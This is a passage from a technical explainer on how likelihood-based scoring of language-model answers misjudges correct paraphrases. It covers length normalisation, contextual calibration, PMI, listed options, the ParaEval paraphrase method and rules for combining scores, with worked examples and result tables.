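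The study has two larger limits as evidence about grading. First, an average of 6.91 is a perplexity of about 1,000, which is very poor, and a stronger model could have a different spread. Poelman and de Lhoneux argue that the inconsistency won't suddenly disappear at larger scales, but they didn't test larger models. Second, they scored no mistranslations, so their results show that correct versions of a sentence can score very differently, but not how often an incorrect version would outscore a correct one. Rewording can also raise the scores of wrong answers, and in tests by Janeiro and colleagues it raised them by nearly as much as those of right answers.

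### Low perplexity on a wrong prediction

Likelihood can also mislead when only one wording is correct. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a task in which a model must copy a string of 0s and 1s exactly. They measure log-perplexity, the average negative log-probability of the correct bits.

Suppose there is an endless bitstring of which the model can copy every opening stretch, always giving the correct next bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than 1/2. The theorem says that for any ε > 0, however small, there is a length beyond which the following holds at every length N: some bitstring of that length exists which the model copies wrongly, although its log-perplexity is below

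−log(1 − γ) + ε

If the model is certain of the original string (γ = 0), the log-perplexity of these failures approaches zero, the best possible score.

The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). If two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, the model's next-token probabilities are almost the same for both. Flipping one bit in a long string that the model copies confidently changes only a tiny fraction of the prompt, so the model still writes out the original string and gets that bit wrong. Log-perplexity averages this one error with all the bits the model got right.

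Suppose a string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives each of the 999 correct bits a probability of 0.999 and the one flipped bit 0.001. Compared with a string in which every bit is correct and has a probability of 0.999, perplexity rises only from 1.001 to 1.008, while the product of the probabilities falls from about 0.37 to 0.00037. Dividing by length hides the error here, and Veličković and colleagues say that this part of their argument depends mainly on averaging.

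The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the usual design for language models, if the numbers that encode each token's position are bounded, as they are in most common schemes. The proof also assumes that the model always picks its most probable token and that no probability reaches zero. It shows that failures exist at sufficient length, but not how long the input must be for a given model or how often such inputs occur in practice. Using a small Transformer and Google's Gemma 3 4B, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the two perplexities converged while the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, although the Gemma results were noisy.

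Their other argument concerns choosing between models, and doesn't depend on averaging over a long string. Imagine a yes-or-no task on which a model has accuracy a and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ. Its log-perplexity is

L = −a log(1 − γ) − (1 − a) log γ

Different combinations of accuracy and confidence can give the same L, and a line through them is an iso-perplexity curve. If confidence rises by Δ, the accuracy needed to keep L unchanged is

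a′ = [L + log(γ − Δ)] / [log(γ − Δ) − log(1 − γ + Δ)]

A model with 75% accuracy and a confidence of 0.95 has higher perplexity than one with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.7, despite being more accurate. It would need 81% accuracy to match the other model's perplexity. An underconfident model can also have higher perplexity than a less accurate one. For example, a model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has higher perplexity than one with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8.

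Whether this is a defect depends on what the score is for. A model that is 95% confident and right 75% of the time is overconfident, so it makes sense to penalize it when trustworthy probabilities matter. But if the only goal is to get the most correct answers, selecting by this score would pick the wrong model.

Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of 1s, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, a copy's perplexity predicted its performance very well (r = −0.94, where −1 is ideal). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to perform better, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

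Paraphrase plays no part in these results, because each task has exactly one correct output and no synonyms share its probability. A perfect correction for wording would therefore leave both problems in place. The averaging problem can be worse in long answers. If a 1,000-token report says once that unemployment "rose" when it fell, the wrong word has only a thousandth of the weight in the average.

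## Adjusting the score for common and rare wordings

"Joblessness declined in May" gets a low score mostly because few people would phrase it that way. The mildest remedies keep the wording and adjust its score. They estimate how much of the low score comes from factors unrelated to the question, such as the answer's length or the rarity of its words, and remove that part. They don't need a list of synonyms, and they require at most one extra run of the model per answer.

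### Dividing by length

Dividing by length assumes that each extra token or character should lower the log-likelihood by about the same amount. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the research group's testing software counts bytes instead of tokens because a per-token score depends on how a particular model splits the text.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that tokenizers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly reflects how rare its words are. If so, dividing the score by the number of tokens already corrects approximately for word frequency, which may explain why it helps.

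Dividing by length does little for the unemployment example. The paraphrase has 27 characters and the error "Unemployment rose in May" has 24, so their log-likelihoods of −6.57 and −2.81 become −0.24 and −0.12 per character. The error still scores much higher because the two sentences are almost the same length but differ in how common their words are.

Length division can also introduce mistakes. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.52 and "yes" 0.48. Dividing each log-probability by the number of characters reverses their order, only because "yes" has one more letter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, noticed this side effect on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it happened to raise some models' accuracy slightly. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that the division often over-corrects and favors long answers.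 In one task from *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, the options differ only slightly in length, and the division lowered accuracy for most models.

Oostermeijer's alternative, "Bayesian accuracy", computes each option's probability given an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. It showed less length bias than either the raw or the divided score. But it corrects only for length, so a rare wording would still score lower than a common one of the same length.

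### Contextual calibration

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that in classification, where the possible answers are a few fixed labels, GPT-3 favored labels that are common words. On DBPedia, a test with 14 equally frequent topics, the model chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Their correction, contextual calibration, measures this bias by giving the model an input with no content. ("Calibration" here means something like zeroing a weighing scale, not matching confidence to accuracy.) The steps for film reviews are:

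1. Put "N/A" where the review would go, and record the probability of each label. In their example GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%, where an unbiased model would give 50%.
2. Run the model on the real review.
3. Divide each label's probability by its "N/A" probability, and choose the label with the highest result.

If a model gives a real review 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", dividing each probability by the one that label gets on an empty input produces scores of 0.97 and 1.05, and the prediction changes to "Negative". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs.

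The gains were sometimes very large. With no examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on DBPedia rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. Losses were rarer and mostly small. The results depend heavily on which empty input is used. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without the correction, 69.1% with "the" as the input and 79.4% with "the man." *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where the supposedly empty input still affects the answer. When the task is to decide whether one text follows from another and both are "N/A", the model favours "entailment", plausibly because the two texts are identical. Dividing by that result adds a new bias to the correction.

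The method also assumes a short list of labels that stays the same across questions, but free-form answers need a separate baseline for each question.

### Dividing by the answer's probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a score that supplies such a baseline, domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). The model scores the answer twice, once after the question q and once after a short neutral prompt d, such as "the answer is:". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

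PMI(s) = log [P(s | q) / P(s | d)]

An answer scores well if it is much more probable after the question than after a neutral prompt. The researchers used a neutral prompt because they found that probabilities with no context varied wildly.

Splitting both probabilities into a meaning part and a wording part shows what the division removes:

P(s | q) / P(s | d) = [P(m | q) / P(m | d)] × [P(s | m, q) / P(s | m, d)]

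If the question doesn't change how likely the model is to use each wording of a given meaning, the last bracket equals 1 and the score doesn't depend on wording. The score is then the factor by which the question raised the probability of the meaning, rather than the probability itself.

The table applies this to the unemployment example with two sets of invented baselines. In case A, the model assigns "fell" and "rose" a probability of 0.1 each without the question. In case B, it assigns 0.35 to "fell" and 0.1 to "rose", perhaps because most of the economic news in its training text reported a fall.

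| Answer | With the question | Baseline A | Ratio A | Baseline B | Ratio B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unemployment fell in May" (reference) | 0.14 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.07 | 2 |
| "Joblessness declined in May" (paraphrase) | 0.0014 | 0.0002 | 7 | 0.0007 | 2 |
| "Unemployment rose in May" (error) | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.02 | 3 |

In case A, the adjustment works as Holtzman and colleagues intended. The paraphrase is a hundred times less likely than the reference, but its baseline is also a hundred times lower, so the two get the same adjusted score, and both score higher than the error. In case B, the error scores highest, above even the reference, which strict likelihood had ranked correctly. This happens even though the model still gives "fell" a total probability of 0.7, against 0.3 for "rose".

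Wiegreffe and colleagues described this weakness in general terms. They saw no reason why PMI should pick the same option as the class totals, and pointed out that PMI lowers the score of any answer that suits many questions, because such an answer has a high baseline probability.

PMI can also fail when the question influences the choice of words. The question contains "unemployment", which presumably makes answers that repeat it more likely. Suppose "Joblessness declined in May" accounts for 0.006 of its meaning's probability without the question and 0.002 with it. Then its baseline in case A is 0.0006, its ratio drops to 2.3, and the error again scores higher than this paraphrase.

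### Results with GPT-3

Holtzman and colleagues tested PMI on 16 sets of questions, with no examples in the prompt. PMI was the most accurate method on most of them at every model size. The table shows some of the results for the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. The last column gives the accuracy of choosing the option with the highest baseline, ignoring the question.

| Test set | Strict likelihood | Average per token | PMI | Baseline alone |
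|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% | 16.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% | 22.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 36.2% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 43.5% |

Guessing would score 20% on CommonsenseQA and about 25% on the others. On the top three sets, the baseline alone does worse than guessing, which means the right answers tend to be less common strings than the wrong ones, so dividing by the baseline helps. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the baseline does better than guessing, so dividing by it throws away useful evidence.

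Holtzman and colleagues offer explanations along these lines. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, and many of the wrong endings, which a model wrote, are odd even without the passage. Many right answers in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are stock phrases. COPA, the cause-and-effect test, doesn't fit the pattern. The baseline alone scored 56.0% there, where guessing gives 50%, yet PMI still raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%.

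Gu and colleagues found much the same division on 15 later base models, including Llama 3. PMI was the best of four scoring rules for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, for ten on ARC-Challenge and for eight on CommonsenseQA, but for none on ARC-Easy or HellaSwag. Their standard therefore prescribes PMI for the first three tests, and *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) does the same. This is sensible for comparing models on familiar tests, but less useful to someone with a new question, who doesn't know whether the right answer has a low baseline.

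The reversed COPA items, in which the model scores the same string after each option, were meant to test whether PMI's gains come from removing competition between wordings. By Bayes' rule, ranking options by PMI is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question, which is roughly what the reversed items measure. PMI on the original items should therefore match plain likelihood on the reversed ones. The two accuracies were close for the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters, at 77.0% and 76.8%, but for the largest model they were 89.2% and 83.6%. The more natural phrasing of the original items may explain this gap, or part of PMI's gain may have nothing to do with competition.

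### Showing the model the options

Wiegreffe and colleagues tried to reduce competition between wordings by listing the answer options in the prompt. A model that has seen the list "puddle, whirlpool bath" should be less likely to put its probability on "bathtub". They compared prompts that gave the question alone, the question with a list of options, and the question with lettered options, where the model supplies only the letter. They also included up to eight solved examples.

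Three of the six models, GPT-3 curie, GPT-3 davinci and OPT 30B, were trained only to predict text. The other three, davinci-instruct-beta, FLAN-T5 XXL and text-davinci-003, were trained further, mostly to follow instructions. The questions came from MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

With lettered options and two examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the second group's predictions on any of the three sets. If competition were the main cause of wrong answers, accuracy should have risen for every model that showed a similar shift. These are the results on MMLU with two examples, where guessing scores 25%:

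| Model | Question only | Question only, PMI | Lettered options | Lettered options, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 34.7% | 36.0% | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.7% | 38.4% | 26.5% | 29.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 39.7% | 42.7% | 42.8% | 29.4% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 39.2% | 43.6% | 41.5% | 30.0% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2% | 38.9% | 55.2% | 39.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 49.7% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 53.4% |

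Seeing the options made FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 much more accurate, but accuracy for OPT and curie fell almost to chance. On CommonsenseQA, OPT learned to reply with a letter but not to pick the right one. The listed answers' share of the probability rose from about 6% to 98%, while accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.8%.

PMI correction helped nearly everywhere when the model saw only the question. When the prompt included lettered options, the two strongest models each lost more than 13 points with the correction. Listing the options left little competition between wordings to correct, and the probability of "B" after a bare "Answer:" is a poor basis for adjusting the score. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advise hiding the options and correcting the score for models trained only on text prediction, but showing the options and leaving the score uncorrected for instruction-tuned models.

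Base models can learn the lettered format too, given enough training. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, whose accuracy on lettered MMLU questions stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. The much stronger Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options and 69.0% when it scored each answer's text without seeing the others. The 69.0% would badly understate what that model can do. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because a model that sees all the options can also weigh them against each other and rule some out. The lettered format also doesn't work for grading freely written answers, because there is no list of options to show.

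### Tests on newer models

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent comparison. It tests whether a scoring rule gives a useful signal while a model is still in training, and it does so without training any graders. The study used 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones (OLMo 3 7B, Apertus 8B and Prelude 9B). One of its measures, non-randomness, is the gap between the best model's score and chance, relative to the noise. The researchers compared pairs of test set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each option won.

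On the small models, PMI won 66% of its comparisons on non-randomness, but only 18% on whether scores rose steadily with training. On the larger models, its non-randomness win rate fell to 17%. Dividing by the number of characters was the preferred correction for both groups, though only narrowly for the small models. Lettered options became more competitive as model size increased, as the earlier results suggest. Qian and colleagues call the differences between the groups suggestive because they had only three larger models. Their win rates also don't measure how much accuracy each rule gains or loses.

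Other work from 2026 gives little reason to expect a single best correction. Janeiro and colleagues found that PMI lowered a small English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 71.6% to 61.2%, and that no common normalisation closed the gap between models trained on the same knowledge. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the chosen option only 58.0% and 63.4% of the time. The researchers reported PMI as their main score because they had chosen it in advance, not because it did best.

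*Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) mixes the rules. For an answer A in context C, its score amounts to

log P(A | C) − (1 − λ) log P(A) + α × length(A)

When α = 0, this is PMI if λ = 0 and plain log-likelihood if λ = 1. The researchers tuned λ and α separately for each language and task, which requires questions with known answers.

### What word frequency leaves out

A frequency correction can prevent rare wording from giving a correct answer a low score if the model already favors the answer's meaning and the baseline reflects little besides word rarity. The correction cannot identify "joblessness declined" and "unemployment fell" as paraphrases, because it scores each string from that string's own two probabilities and does not compare meanings.

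The adjustment also cannot help when the model assigns the wrong meaning a higher probability. If "Unemployment fell in May" and "Unemployment rose in May" have equal baselines, dividing by them does not change which one scores higher.

Accepting or rejecting a single answer is even harder. No probability exceeds 1, so the PMI ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the baseline. A "yes" with a baseline of 0.5 can't get a ratio above 2, even when the model is certain and right, while "Unemployment rose in May" gets 3 in both cases above. Any threshold low enough to accept that "yes" would also accept the error.

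## Scoring each answer in several wordings

Scoring an answer in several wordings is a more direct remedy than correcting for word frequency. The answer's score then depends on the scores of "Joblessness declined in May", "Unemployment fell in May" and other sentences that give the same answer.

The idea comes from machine translation, where almost every sentence has many correct translations. BLEU, long the dominant automatic measure, counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the reference "This did not bother anybody". The translation "Nobody was bothered by this" is just as good but overlaps little with it. BLEU's designers allowed for several references, but few test sets include them because they are expensive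 to write.

Extra references have helped less than one might expect. Bawden and colleagues found only slight gains in agreement with human ratings, even when people wrote the paraphrases. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) asked linguists to reword a set of reference translations as much as possible. Replacing the original set with the reworded one raised BLEU's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.88 to 0.91. Using four sets of references together gave 0.90.

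### How ParaEval works

Janeiro and colleagues brought the idea to multiple-choice tests in June 2026 with a method called ParaEval. It has five steps:

1. A strong language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the main experiments, answers the question in its own words. If the answer is correct, it becomes an extra wording of the correct option.
2. The same model paraphrases every option, right and wrong, in short, medium and long versions. Each option gets up to five new wordings.
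3. A program removes duplicates, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It also removes any new wording that matches a wording of a different option. The original wordings always stay.
4. The model under test gives every remaining wording a log-likelihood after the question.
5. Each option receives the score of its most probable wording, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

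For an option a with a set of wordings W(a), the score is

score(a) = max log P(s | q), over all wordings s in W(a)

Suppose a test's options are "Joblessness declined in May", which is correct, and "Unemployment rose in May", which is wrong. If the paraphraser supplies "Unemployment fell in May" for the correct option, that option's score rises from −6.57 to −1.97. Unless the wrong option also gains a better wording, its score stays at −2.81 and the correct option scores higher.

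The same thing happened with an ecology question from ARC-Easy. A small English model scored the wrong option "mutualism" (−3.6) higher than the correct "parasite-host" (−4.2). The paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5, which changed the model's choice to the correct answer.

### Models trained on the same content

Testing this method requires models trained on the same content in different words. Janeiro and colleagues trained English and Spanish models from scratch, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Spanish models learned from a machine translation of the English models' training text. Each language had its own tokenizer, with about five characters per token in both. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter English model on text they had translated into Spanish and back, so that only the wording differed.

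The gap between English and Spanish depends heavily on the prompt. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model led the Spanish model by 5.3 points when both prompts used the English labels "Question" and "Answer" and gave no solved examples. The lead fell to 4.0 when the Spanish model's prompt used Spanish labels, and to 1.8 when five solved examples were also added. Over three training runs with this last prompt, the lead averaged 2.30 points. ParaEval used the same prompt, so 2.30 is the right baseline for it. Starting from 5.3 would credit ParaEval with improvements from the prompt.

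These are the averages for the smallest models, with accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| Test | English | Spanish | Gap | English, ParaEval | Spanish, ParaEval | Gap, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 72.3 | 70.0 | 2.30 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 0.28 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.6 | 37.5 | 1.14 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 44.4 | 43.6 | 0.82 | 41.3 | 41.5 | −0.16 |
| MMLU | 33.5 | 30.9 | 2.68 | 34.4 | 33.9 | 0.49 |

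The MMLU gap also shrank for the larger models, from 3.80 to 0.52 points at 3 billion parameters and from 3.40 to 0.40 at 8 billion. On ARC-Easy, the larger models had almost no gap to begin with.

The back-translated model gives clearer evidence about the effect of wording, because both models in the comparison use English. Without ParaEval, it trailed the ordinary English model by 2.3 points on ARC-Easy and 4.4 on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, it trailed by 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and led by 1.3 on HellaSwag.

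Janeiro and colleagues obtained these results for the usual score corrections, none of which closed the gap, on ARC-Easy with English labels and no examples:

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 71.6 | 66.3 | 5.3 |
| Divided by characters | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |
| Divided by tokens | 65.7 | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| PMI | 61.2 | 56.9 | 4.4 |
| Written answer, exact match | 33.1 | 33.2 | −0.1 |

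They take the last row as a sign that the two models know about the same amount. But for that row they also switched to five-example prompts in each model's own language, which shrinks the gap under plain likelihood too. ParaEval works less well when combined with division by the number of characters. With the better prompt, that combination reduced the gap only from 4.3 to 2.5.

The gap generally shrank as the number of wordings increased. The researchers pooled paraphrases from Claude, GPT and Gemini models and drew random sets of different sizes. On ARC-Easy, the gap between the smallest models fell from 2.3 points with only the original wording to 0.5 with thirteen wordings per option.

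### Why the wrong options need new wordings too

Janeiro and colleagues also tried rewording only the correct answer, and their paper gives several figures for the effect. The introduction mentions gaps of more than 6 points and then a gain of 5 to 8, while section 4.3 reports gains of about 8, 14 and 14 points on ARC-Easy for the three model sizes. The full results explain most of these differences and are a better guide, since the gain varies by test. The gain of 8 is for the smallest English model on ARC-Easy (from 72.3% to 79.9%), and both gains of 14 are for larger models on ARC-Challenge. They also show gains of just under 6 points on HellaSwag and 29 on MMLU, where the smallest English model rose from 33.3% to 62.5%.

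Rewording only the correct answer makes it more likely to be chosen by chance, so these gains are not evidence of hidden knowledge. On a four-option question, the correct answer can have six wordings while each wrong answer has one, and a model that chose among the nine strings at random would be right two times in three. Rewording only the wrong options lowered the smallest English model's accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 12 points. A test has to reword every option to give each answer a similar chance.

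ParaEval's first step departs slightly from this rule. The paraphraser's own answer can add a natural wording to the correct option, but never to a wrong one. This could raise accuracy a little for reasons unrelated to the tested model's knowledge.

Rewording every option can lower a score. On ARC-Easy, it lowered the English score from 72.3% to 70.5%. In the run the researchers examined in detail, 102 English answers changed from wrong to right and 149 from right to wrong. In Spanish, the changes nearly balanced, with 126 from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong. In English, the best new wording raised the log-likelihood of wrong options by 1.79 on average and that of right options by 1.50.

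Janeiro and colleagues conclude that some wrong options had been easy to dismiss because they were poorly phrased. In one example that supports this, the model originally scored the correct "They slow down" (−9.9) above "They speed up" (−12.5). With the best new wordings, "Their speed decreases" (−8.2) and "Their speed increases" (−8.1), the wrong answer scored higher. The new sentences differ in a single word, so the model probably never reliably distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

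In a less convincing example, the correct option "the direction of the motion" stayed at −7.2 because no paraphrase improved on it. The wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" rose from −20.8 to −4.4 when it was reworded as "distance traveled". Because that is a stock phrase, ParaEval may have created a wording advantage here instead of removing one.

### Maximum, sum or average

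Once an option has several scores, a rule must combine them. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to each of three wordings of the right answer and 0.15 to the only listed wording of the wrong answer.

| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.10 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0.15 | Right |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.15 | Wrong |

Now suppose the paraphraser adds a clumsy wording of the wrong answer, with a probability of 0.001. The maximum stays at 0.15 and the sum rises by only 0.001, but the average drops to about 0.076, which changes the selected answer. The average therefore depends on how many odd wordings the paraphraser writes. Janeiro and colleagues tested an average of log-likelihoods, which penalises rare wordings even more, and it widened the ARC-Easy gap to 4.84 points.

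They take the maximum because they want to know whether the model has learned a fact in any form. They argue that an average or a sum would instead measure whether the model gives high probability to all the phrasings. This is a fair objection to the average but not to the sum, because unlikely wordings never lower a sum. If one wording has a probability of 0.15 and five others have almost none, the sum is still at least 0.15.

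The sum also has a better theoretical basis, because over a complete meaning class it equals the total in Wiegreffe and colleagues' ideal rule. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that confidence should belong to the class and be the same for all equivalent wordings. A maximum over the whole class would also give them all one score, but only the class totals add up to 1 across meanings. In the invented case, the sums match how often sampled answers would be right (30%) and wrong in the listed way (15%).

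The maximum identifies the meaning of the most probable single string. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes the same contrast on a smaller scale. Its scoring rule adds the probabilities of an option's tokenisation variants, such as versions with and without a leading space. An option with two variants at 0.25 each therefore outscores an option with one variant at 0.40, although a model that always picks its most probable token would write the second option.

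In practice, nobody has every wording of an answer, which is a better argument for using the maximum. The maximum requires only the most probable wording, while the sum requires wordings that cover most of each answer's probability, or at least a similar share of it for every answer. Suppose the correct answer, "unemployment fell", has a total probability of 0.7 and the error, "unemployment rose", has 0.3, but the listed wordings cover a fifth of the first total and nine-tenths of the second. The partial sums are then 0.14 and 0.27, so summing selects the error.

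A sum can also count the same probability twice if one wording is the beginning of another, as with "2" and "200" earlier. ParaEval asks for both short and long wordings, which makes such overlaps likely. Taking the maximum avoids double counting but favors the shorter of two overlapping wordings.

With few wordings, adding up their probabilities and taking only the largest seldom give very different scores. The sum of n probabilities lies between the largest of them and n times the largest. With six wordings per option, the two rules can favor different options only if the probabilities of the options' most probable wordings are within a factor of six of each other, or 1.79 in log-likelihood.

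The experiments fit this. On ARC-Easy, the smallest models had a gap of 0.58 points with the sum and 0.28 with the maximum, but English accuracy was slightly higher with the sum, at 71.2% against 70.5%. On ARC-Challenge, the gap at 3 billion parameters was 1.37 with the sum and 0.51 with the maximum, and English accuracy was again slightly higher with the sum. Janeiro and colleagues prefer the maximum because it generally leaves smaller gaps, but that is a reason to prefer it only if the true gap is zero. The maximum seems safer for a short, uneven list of wordings, and the sum for a list that covers most of each class.

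### Missing and faulty wordings

Six wordings are a small sample. Bawden and colleagues cite work suggesting that a single sentence may have billions of valid translations, and a long answer presumably has a comparable number of paraphrases. If the paraphraser doesn't produce a wording to which the tested model assigns a high probability, the option's score stays too low.

Paraphrasing can also change an answer's meaning. Janeiro and colleagues checked for this by having two of the paper's authors judge 20 paraphrases in each language. They accepted all 20 in Spanish and 19 in English. The rejected paraphrase changed "wind direction and amount of erosion" into a description of how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows, although the question asked for two terms. One failure in 20 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. Even if the rate were 5%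 and faults were independent, a question with three wrong options and five new wordings of each would have a 54% chance of including at least one faulty wording.

Research on translation might suggest that a few inaccurate paraphrases hardly matter. In *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to write ten new versions of each reference translation and scored each translation by its best match. Another GPT-3.5 model judged that 94.6% of the new versions had the right meaning, and removing the versions that failed such a check made almost no difference to the results. Averaging over the references usually did worse than taking the best match.

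Taking the maximum is riskier in ParaEval than in translation, however. A faulty reference translation affects the score only if the translation under test resembles it, but a faulty wording in ParaEval can affect the score whenever the model assigns it a high probability, and a change of meaning can raise that probability. In a genetics question, the wrong option that genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations scored −30.3. Its paraphrase, "Genes can skip generations", scored −12.7, which was higher than the correct answer. The paraphrase resembles a common remark about inherited traits and is arguably less obviously false than the original.

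The choice of paraphraser matters too. On MMLU, paraphrases from Claude, GPT and Gemini all reduced the gap between the smallest models from 2.5 points to 0.5 or less. On HellaSwag, the results diverged at every size:

| Model size | Original gap | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 billion | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 8 billion | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

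Janeiro and colleagues describe the reduction as independent of the paraphraser, but on HellaSwag only Claude's paraphrases removed most of the gap.

### Several reference answers for written responses

When a model writes its own answer, a grader can compare it with a list of accepted wordings instead of a single reference. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) added alternative names from a database, so that "Tim Cook" would count when the reference was "Timothy Donald Cook". An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched any name on the list. The measured accuracy of one system rose from 49.9% to 54.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 34.9% to 36.4% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 18.9% to 19.6% on SQuAD.

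Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged 145 of the 150 correct. The names caused more errors when the researchers also used them to find training passages. Sixteen of 50 new training examples for SQuAD were wrong. For example, one question asked for a football club's nickname. The answer was "the people's club", but the database offered "Everton F. C." as an equivalent, which refers to the same club but doesn't answer the question.

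Janeiro and colleagues extended the reference lists for their English and Spanish models in a similar way. These are the gaps in exact-match accuracy before and after:

| Model size | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.22 | 0.03 | 6.12 | 4.36 |
| 3 billion | 1.22 | −0.59 | 8.87 | 6.60 |
| 8 billion | −0.58 | −0.80 | 6.12 | 2.20 |

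The largest models' gap on Natural Questions grew slightly in Spanish's favor, and much of the TriviaQA gap remained. The researchers changed the prompts at the same time as the references, so the figures don't show how much the new references contributed. When three LLM judges marked the TriviaQA answers instead, the gaps fell below 2 points, which suggests that the extended lists still missed many correct Spanish answers.

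### Does a smaller gap mean a better test?

A bad test can also shrink the gap between two models' scores. If a bug replaced half of each model's answers with random guesses, a gap of 2.30 points would shrink to about 1.15. ParaEval must therefore preserve real differences as well as remove false ones.

There is some evidence that ParaEval preserves real differences between models. Under standard scoring, the 8-billion-parameter English model beat the 1-billion-parameter one by 10.2 points on HellaSwag and 7.7 on MMLU. With ParaEval, the leads were 10.3 and 7.7. Random noise would have reduced these leads.

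The assumption that the true gap is zero is harder to check. Three LLM judges gave a sample of the Spanish training documents an average of 4.5 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so some content was probably lost or changed. Two models may also learn different amounts from equal training text. There is no reason to expect the larger public models that Janeiro and colleagues tested, with 70 to 120 billion parameters, to know the two languages equally well. ParaEval reduced the gap for Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge from 7.3 to 6.3 points, and the remaining gap could be real.

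Removing a bias between two models does not make likelihood a good measure of what either model can do. ParaEval raised the English accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on ARC-Challenge only from 66.2% to 66.5%, while the closely related Llama 3 70B reached 93.7% with lettered options.

Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, found a similar difference across 95 models and ten datasets. They turned each answer option into a full statement, usually with the same sentence structure for every option in a question, and chose the statement with the lowest perplexity. Accuracy by this method rose only slowly with model size. When they instead showed the models the question and options and asked for an answer, small models often scored lower than they had by perplexity, but large ones scored far higher. The statements still differed somewhat in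 wording, but that alone seems unlikely to explain why the large models scored lower by perplexity.

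## Averaging, weighting or pooling token probabilities

Paraphrase lists take work to write and are never complete. Some remedies avoid them by changing how the token probabilities of a single wording combine into a score. Strict likelihood multiplies these probabilities, so one unlikely word can give an otherwise probable answer a low score. Averaging limits the effect of any one word, and weighting reduces the influence of words that matter little to the meaning. Pooling adds the probability of other words that would have expressed the same claim.

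### Averaging instead of multiplying

Yu and colleagues, who developed the training method RLPR, illustrate the problem with two sets of token probabilities that differ only in the first token:

| Rule | 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.185 | 0.316 | 1.71 |
| Average | 0.537 | 0.550 | 1.02 |

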